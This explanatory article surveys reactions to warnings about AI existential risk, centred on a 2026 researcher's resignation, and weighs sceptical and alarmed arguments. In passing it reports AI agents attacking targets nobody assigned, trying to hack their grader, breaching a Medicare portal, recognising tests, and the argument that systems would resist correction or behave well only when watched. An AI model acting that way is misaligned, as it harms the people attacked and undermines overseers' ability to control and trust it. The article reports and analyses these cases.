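# How people respond to warnings about AI: dismissal, alarm and what individuals can do

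## What the warnings say and how they reached a mass audience

Since the 1960s a small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have warned that machines more capable than people could end human civilisation or damage it permanently. For most of that time the warning circulated among specialists. It reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted his reasons on the social network X.

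*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes the risk of a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Most of the warnings concern *superintelligence*, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. One route to it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Some writers expect this to lead to a *singularity*, a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast for people to foresee or control.

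*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A person's *P(doom)* is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone can expect superintelligence in three years and think it will probably turn out well, or expect it in fifty and think it will kill everyone. People who think a catastrophe is likely are often called *doomers*, usually by opponents, though some have adopted the label. A stated P(doom) is hard to interpret. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) complained that people who talk about existential risk mean very different things by it. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks the probability of AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, is well worth debating.

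### The argument in four premises

Versions of the argument for catastrophe differ in detail, but most of them rest on these premises:

1. AI companies will build very capable systems, up to and including superintelligence.
2. Those systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend.
3. People may be unable to correct them.
4. This could happen soon, in years rather than generations.

People who hold premise 1 point to the progress of the last few years and to recursive self-improvement. In his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. Lambert agrees that AI tools speed up research but expects much smaller returns. He argues that people still have to build the models and divide up the resources, and that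 AI remains weak at intuition, creativity and some kinds of reasoning.

Premise 2 comes from how developers make these systems. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The tendencies that score well in training may not be the ones developers intended, and researchers call the work of closing that gap *alignment*. KPBS (2025) reported that some of those who warn about AI think the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder.

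Premise 3 needs its own argument, because people ordinarily repair or switch off a machine that misbehaves. The usual argument is that a system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that aim and controls more money and computing power. A capable system would then have a reason to resist correction even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving. It might also behave well for as long as people were observing it. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that current models already recognise when they are being tested and reason about it. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

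The first three premises make a catastrophe possible, and the fourth makes it urgent. Each of the first three matters only if the one before it holds, so a P(doom) is in effect the product of their probabilities. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 90%, premise 2 a probability of 50% if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 a probability of 25% if both are true, counting only permanent failures. These invented figures give 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.25, or about 11%. A second person who gives 90%, 20% and 5% ends up at 0.9%. Their estimates of the danger differ about twelvefold, even though both put the chance that superintelligence is coming at 90%.

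A few people accept that AI may replace humanity but don't see this as a reason to stop developing it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quoted Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". Their dispute with the people issuing warnings is about values, so evidence on the four premises would not settle it.

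### Warnings from 1965 to 2025

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the core of premise 1 in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called such a machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition already contains premise 3, though Good did not dwell on it.

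In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He popularised the word "singularity" for this event. The subject gained respectability from industry in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay about it for *Wired*. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

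*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave premises 2 and 3 their fullest treatment. He argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a machine's intelligence is no reason to expect it to be benevolent. He also described a system that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough not to need its makers' approval. Some of the people who were about to build the technology read the book. In 2015 Sam Altman, later the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* cited the line in 2026.

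In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to advanced AI development, with Elon Musk among the backers. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely, and he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The same month, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no argument and drew its force from its signatories, who included Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

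In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at book length for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They dropped the "may" from premises 2 and 3. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or what the builder intended.

### The second week of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Lichtenberg notes, over 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders.

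On 8 September, Coxon published a thread of seven posts accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduced most of the thread. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so were trying to get there first. He thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

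He was more guarded in interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he told CNN there was "no risk of extinction" from current models, which could at worst hack into something and do great damage to infrastructure. He feared a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would do later, which is a milder charge than the one in his thread.

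Axios reported that the first post had more than 115 million views on 9 September. On 10 September Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million, and Casey Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) gave 159 million. The personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recorded 169 million on 13 September, and the newsletter Understanding AI put the figure above 170 million in the week after the resignation. Roughly two-thirds of the views came in the first day or so. PBS wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million *people* overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

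Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and kept his job there, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Like Coxon, he rated the risk from present models as low. According to Newton, the reply had 41 million views by 10 September.

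The two statements cover different periods and make different kinds of claim. Coxon's "end of the decade" was little more than four years off, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues thought *could* happen and gave no probability, whereas Hubinger gave his own numerical estimate. Neither statement is a measurement, but Hubinger's shows that a person with inside knowledge and a reason to protect his employer was willing to put the danger that high in public.

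Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg counts Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause AI development as part of the response, but Sanders had been working on it before Coxon resigned.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, Anthropic included, and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. That is premise 2 in miniature. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater capabilities could take over the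 entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
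- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time and drew replies within hours. At 11 a.m. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the direction was correct and the details needed work.

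Other executives refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely by itself, Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities".

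David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quoted Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, calling the proposal "a cartel by any other name". Both are examples of *dismissal by motive*, which means rejecting a warning because of who issues it and what they gain. Lambert's view of extinction is a *dismissal on substance*, because he thinks the claim itself is too improbable to matter.

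The executives who agreed with Coxon agreed to less than he asked for. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but the blogger paddo pointed out that the agreement covered only the diagnosis. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman said that progress would remain rapid, only slower than it could otherwise be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 2026, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic. He also proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

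### Traces outside the industry

The Wall Street Journal, in a report that Hindustan Times republished, described signs from that week that the subject had spread beyond the technology world. Page views of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the article. Soares's publisher told him that he had sold more books on the Wednesday than he usually does in a week. "The message never broke containment until now," he said. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals on the Wednesday and Thursday, which was unusual for it. One of the donations was for $40,000.

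Two parents asked Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, what was going on while he was watching his daughter play field hockey. Constituents and fellow lawmakers asked him similar questions all week. In Miami, the Rev. Christopher Benek took several questions about AI at a Wednesday Bible study, and one of his worship leaders told him that "this feels next level because it's everywhere in the press now". A mental health counsellor in Detroit sent her group chats a link to Coxon's CNN interview. A few people agreed with her, and others, she said, "think I'm the weird friend".

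These reports are good evidence that the subject spread, but they give little idea of how far. Gottheimer co-chairs a House commission on AI and Benek had published a guide to AI for church leaders, so worried acquaintances would naturally turn to them. The Wikipedia figure is a multiple, and ten times a modest readership may still be modest. Looking up an article or buying a book is also a sign of *salience*, how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, and a reader may come away unpersuaded. The Journal also reported that an executive coach had talked to about a dozen chief executives of young technology companies at an event on the Thursday, and that none of them took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity. The newspaper itself described the view that AI *will* cause extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts.

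### Why this post spread when earlier ones did not

Others had left AI companies with much the same message. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that the companies would make responsible decisions by themselves. Jan Leike's post about his resignation from OpenAI, also in 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views. Several writers have conjectured why Coxon's did so much better, but nobody has tested their explanations, and it is hard to see how anyone could with only one event to explain.

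The blogger paddo attributes the warning's spread to the replies. The companies' staff had kept quiet after earlier resignations, but this time Hubinger and other serving researchers said Coxon was right, which brought one man's claim closer to a disclosure. Their replies may well have kept people discussing the warning. But Hubinger's reply had only about a quarter as many views as the original post, so many people who saw the warning may never have seen the confirmation. Hubinger had also been saying such things publicly since at least 2022, to little effect.

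Lambert and Lichtenberg think the public had changed. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face attack and impressive AI results in mathematics had since dried out. Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and in a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. (Fortune states that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article.) A change in public opinion fits well with the silence that met Saunders and Leike, and fairly well with the case of Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning. It fits less well with the employees' letter of July 2026, which had over 1,100 signatures and came out in much the same climate.

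Perhaps the wording mattered. Lambert says that "fear sells" and that extinction is the simplest story available. The employees' letter asked for policy tools. Sharma wrote about peril from AI and other dangers and about his own integrity, and he left to study poetry. Within a few sentences, Coxon named two companies, said that their product could kill everyone and gave a date. But blunt wording alone cannot have been enough, because Yudkowsky and Soares's book has an even blunter title and had already been on sale for a year.

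Preparation also helped the thread spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, which published 18 minutes before his thread went up. According to paddo, three accounts that post on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of AI safety, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert considers all this normal media practice and thinks nobody involved expected the result. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, that the decision was his own, and that a response on this scale "is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture".

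The remaining explanation is luck. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on the "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it more. A trivial accident, such as which accounts share a post in its first minutes, can start a cascade, which can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. If luck explains the difference in reach, Coxon's 170 million views are no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma, whose post had 1 million.

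## The view that the catastrophe will not happen

People who think Coxon's warning is wrong disagree about where the error lies. Hardly any reject all four premises. Most accept one or two and reject another, so a reply to one sceptic often doesn't address another's objection. Many also expect AI to do other kinds of serious harm.

### From hostile machines to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) two days after Coxon's thread. Cooper, a CNN presenter, had interviewed Coxon. Marcus defended Coxon against attacks on his character and thought his account of his colleagues' beliefs was credible. But he rejected those beliefs, partly because people who know how to build models may know little about how the rest of the world works.

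Marcus accepts that superintelligence will presumably exist one day (premise 1). He does not think that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", so he rejects premises 2 and 4 for the near future. His main objection applies even if all the premises are true. If a superintelligent system wanted power and nobody could unplug it, it would still need a way to kill every human being, and Marcus writes that he has never seen anyone who issues these warnings explain one with any sophistication. He thinks they underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

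Yudkowsky usually replies that a beginner at chess cannot predict which moves a grandmaster will play but can be sure of losing. This assumes that the physical world, like a chessboard, always offers the cleverer player a way to win. Other writers have tried to describe how an AI could win. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the passage with open disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Nobody has shown that a machine could make such weapons unnoticed or that drones could find everyone the weapons missed.

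Marcus's objection is strong against extinction by 2030 but weaker against a permanent loss of control that people survive. He does not claim that AI is safe. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he told Fox Business in October 2026 that AI would cost human lives and that self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough. He took much the same position in 2023. *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (CGTN, 2023) reports that he signed the March letter asking for a pause but not the statement on extinction that followed in May. Some of the statement's signatories were building the technology, and he asked why they were working on it if they believed what they had signed.

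### Whether present methods lead to superintelligence

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He doubts that the leading companies are on a path to superintelligence, because they build on large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). He argues that predicting text does not give a system a working model of the physical world, a lasting memory or the ability to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues a different design. He still expects machines to surpass people eventually, so his argument is mainly an objection to premise 4.

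LeCun has also made the argument mathematically. If each token has a small probability *e* of making an answer irrecoverably wrong, and these errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

The calculation is sound, but its assumptions are doubtful. Since late 2024 companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often notice and correct their own mistakes. Because such errors are recoverable, *e* may be far smaller than the rate at which models make mistakes. LeCun's claim about world models is harder to test, because critics can always attribute a model's success to something short of understanding.

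Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself, and so to premise 1. He gives his reasons in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had challenged him to a debate. Pinker thinks that people who issue the warnings treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. An earlier exchange, which Richard Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, covers similar ground.

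In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word and that later models will surpass GPT-6. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason to expect that just below the human level. He cited studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates, and something similar in birds. He also noted that the AI models that translate best tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is good evidence that abilities rise together, but it doesn't show how far they will rise. It also doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. That limit affects AI research less because its experiments run on computers.

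### Whether the systems would have dangerous aims

Pinker also denies premise 2. According to a summary of his letter on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家:渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, he thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. His example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. LeCun has made the same point, and adds that engineers can design systems around objectives and guardrails that people choose.

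Premise 2 requires only that a system pursue some aim, however mundane, that its makers did not intend. It doesn't require a drive to dominate. According to the usual argument for premise 3, even a mundane aim would give the system a reason to resist correction. Pinker's criticism is stronger against the further assumption that a machine would pursue one aim and ignore everything else. Present models don't obviously work like that, and their makers have good reason to prevent it.

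In a debate in October 2023, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope went further and said that alignment had been "basically solved". His opponent, Liron Shapira, published a recording as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope based his argument on the behaviour of existing systems. Shapira replied that someone surveying the Earth a million years ago would have seen fish that swim and beavers that build dams, but nothing to suggest that one species would go to the Moon.

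The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is hard to reconcile with Pope's claim, because the agents went after targets that nobody had given them. It is weaker evidence against Pinker's point about domination, since an agent can cheat on a test without wanting to rule anyone. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses a separate case in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Korman saw this as a mundane danger that the companies' preoccupation with a coming "machine god" was making worse. He and the people he criticises agree that the agent should not have done this, but they disagree about whether the same fault in a far more capable agent would still be an ordinary security problem.

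### Slow adoption and human control

The fullest case against premises 3 and 4 is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in hospitals, courts and other regulated settings where mistakes can do serious harm.

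The two authors argue that slow adoption would give people time to correct mistakes. They also deny that control depends on giving a model the right values. Organisations already restrict employees and software with limited permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and they can do the same with AI. In their view, a capable AI gains power only when people give it the means to act. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than try to stop the technology from spreading.

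This argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for agents that act through the internet, because an agent that escapes from a test can act without anyone adopting it. AI companies are also the quickest adopters of their own tools, and the fear of recursive self-improvement is about what happens inside those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the July attack was a failure of ordinary security, which can be improved. In November 2026 Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarised Kapoor's latest view, from a panel of experts in *Wired*. He said that AI might give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, because defences take time to adapt. This is consistent with the essay as long as the advantage is temporary.

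### The demand for evidence

Some sceptics object to the whole chain of reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint about abstract arguments that add "one dubious assumption after another". In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Neil Chilson wrote that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the pair offer a daisy chain of thought instead. Mediafax reported that Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety specialist on the *Wired* panel, thinks people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment.

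Arithmetic partly supports the view that the catastrophe will not happen. If the catastrophe requires four steps, each with a probability of 50%, the probability of all four is about 6%, and people tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story. But 6% is still an alarming figure for human extinction. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as several companies each building a system that might go wrong. And it is a strong claim too that people will certainly keep control of machines far more capable than themselves.

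Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the AI safety community. The three work at the start-up Mechanize, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. That objection is fair for an event nobody could study afterwards, but people should still name the smaller, earlier observations that would change their minds.

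### The comparison with religion

The phrase "rapture of the nerds" compares the singularity to the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. It is usually credited to the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, one of whose characters used a version of it in a 1998 novel. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked the comparison out in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found three features of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in the popular books of roboticists and futurists:

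- a sense of alienation from the present world
- the expectation of a new and perfect one
- the promise of new bodies fit to live in it, in this case by uploading minds to machines.

The people Geraci studied were mostly looking forward to the event. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion and AI, has since written about despair as well as hope in these expectations, and about religious imagery among people who consider themselves secular. Critics of the 2026 alarm make the comparison more loosely. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described Stephen Hawking's warnings as prophecies that people received with "guru-like gravitas", and argued that the industry draws on a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

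Geraci and Singler's work is good evidence about the form of the belief, and helps to explain why the story is easy to tell, why it attracts committed communities and why people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction often describe the same event. It does not contradict any of the four premises. People described nuclear war in the language of Revelation even though the bombs were real. The resemblance to religious apocalypse is also incomplete, because most people who give these warnings promise no rescue for believers and expect to die with everyone else.

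Still, the comparison can weaken the evidence from how many people believe the story, if they would find it compelling whether or not it was true. Their number would be even weaker evidence if believers moved the date after every failed prediction and never lowered their confidence. That would be a fault in how they treat evidence, and readers can check their forecasts for it.

### Forecasts that failed

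Many confident forecasts predicted powerful AI too early. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, though he had also written that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

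Sceptics have made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI. Alexander collected Pinker's statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander contrasted this with the later progress of the GPT models and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, that OpenAI attributes to an internal model. According to IT之家, Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

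New results soon cast doubt on other sceptical forecasts. In June 2024 François Chollet, who had designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to resist memorisation, helped launch a prize for solving them with the slogan that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. That December OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the puzzles, using a great deal of computing power. In November 2024 Marcus declared that language models had reached diminishing returns. Models kept improving, but largely because companies added training in lengthy reasoning, so he can still claim he was right about the older method of making models bigger.

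The premature forecasts are a good reason to distrust exact dates, and so to be cautious about premise 4, but they are weak evidence that the event will never come. Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, so the record of past forecasts could only contain failures. The sceptics' mistakes were about what models could soon do, and a person can be badly wrong about that and still be right that people will keep control.

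Pinker noted in November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. That was the most likely year in the forecasts behind *AI 2027* at the time of publication, but their medians were somewhat later, and the scenario puts the extermination in mid-2030. An uneventful 2027 would count against the scenario's timeline for AI progress but would not test its account of the ending.

### Why some of the public disagreed in 2023

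Members of the public who reject the warning rarely make the same arguments as Marcus or LeCun. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, with some answers falling into more than one.

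| Reason given | Share of those who disagreed | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | None directly; it denies the conclusion |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Premise 4 |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Premise 3 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | Premises 1 and 2 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | None |
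| AI has no body | 0.6% | Premise 3 |

The most common reason is that other problems matter more, which a person can believe while accepting every premise of the argument. The statement's wording probably encouraged this answer by inviting people to compare AI with nuclear war, and many wrote that AI was not as bad. Others mentioned climate change. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% gave other priorities as a reason, compared with 27.8% of older respondents.

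"Not yet" is the only reason in the table that could be true now and false later. One person wrote that Siri could not even take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) reported that someone on X was still raising the objection that AI has no body after Coxon's thread, asking "who is the physical actuator there?" The usual answer is that a system with internet access can pay people to act for it or deceive them into doing so.

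Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the US population, and its researchers warn that people may not know their own reasons. The answers also predate most of the events that brought the subject to a mass audience, so the percentages may not describe people who disagree now.

### Why experts disagree

Experts' estimates of P(doom) vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%, and in 2023 LeCun put it below 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why. He emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. Of the participants, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and about ten were AI safety researchers.

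Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an agent that might escape control and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so some people evidently believe both.

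Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Only 21% knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that almost any aim gives a system a reason to preserve itself. The people least familiar with such concepts were the least worried. Of those who knew the term *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

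The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was real but small, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Reading about the arguments may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them, and those who find the arguments weak may stop early and never learn the vocabulary. The correlation doesn't prove that the arguments are right, just as theologians knowing more doctrine than atheists doesn't prove that God exists. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue just as well that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work.

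Field ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the warnings changed opinions by a clearly measurable amount. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because 87 people reached the last part of the survey and the reading took less than five minutes. But it does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

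The sample has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a much larger survey from 2024, which covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences. Over half of them put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. So confident denial is a minority position among AI researchers, although a majority can be wrong about a technology that does not exist yet.

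### Observations that would count for or against it

The sceptics' position on premise 1 would be stronger if progress flattened for several years while companies kept spending more on computing. It would be weaker if systems built on language models began making major discoveries without human direction. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a related bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that no AI would manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote soon afterwards that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as unverified. A confirmed proof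 would be strong evidence against the view that language models' abilities are narrowly limited, but it would be little evidence about whether people can control them.

Premise 2 would look weaker if unrequested attacks and cheating became rarer as models grew more capable, including in situations that the models did not recognise as tests, and stronger if this behaviour persisted after developers had tried hard to remove it. The most informative event for premise 3 would be if a system's operators tried to stop it and failed for days or weeks. A long series of incidents that people contained quickly would support Narayanan and Kapoor, especially if the agents were becoming more capable.

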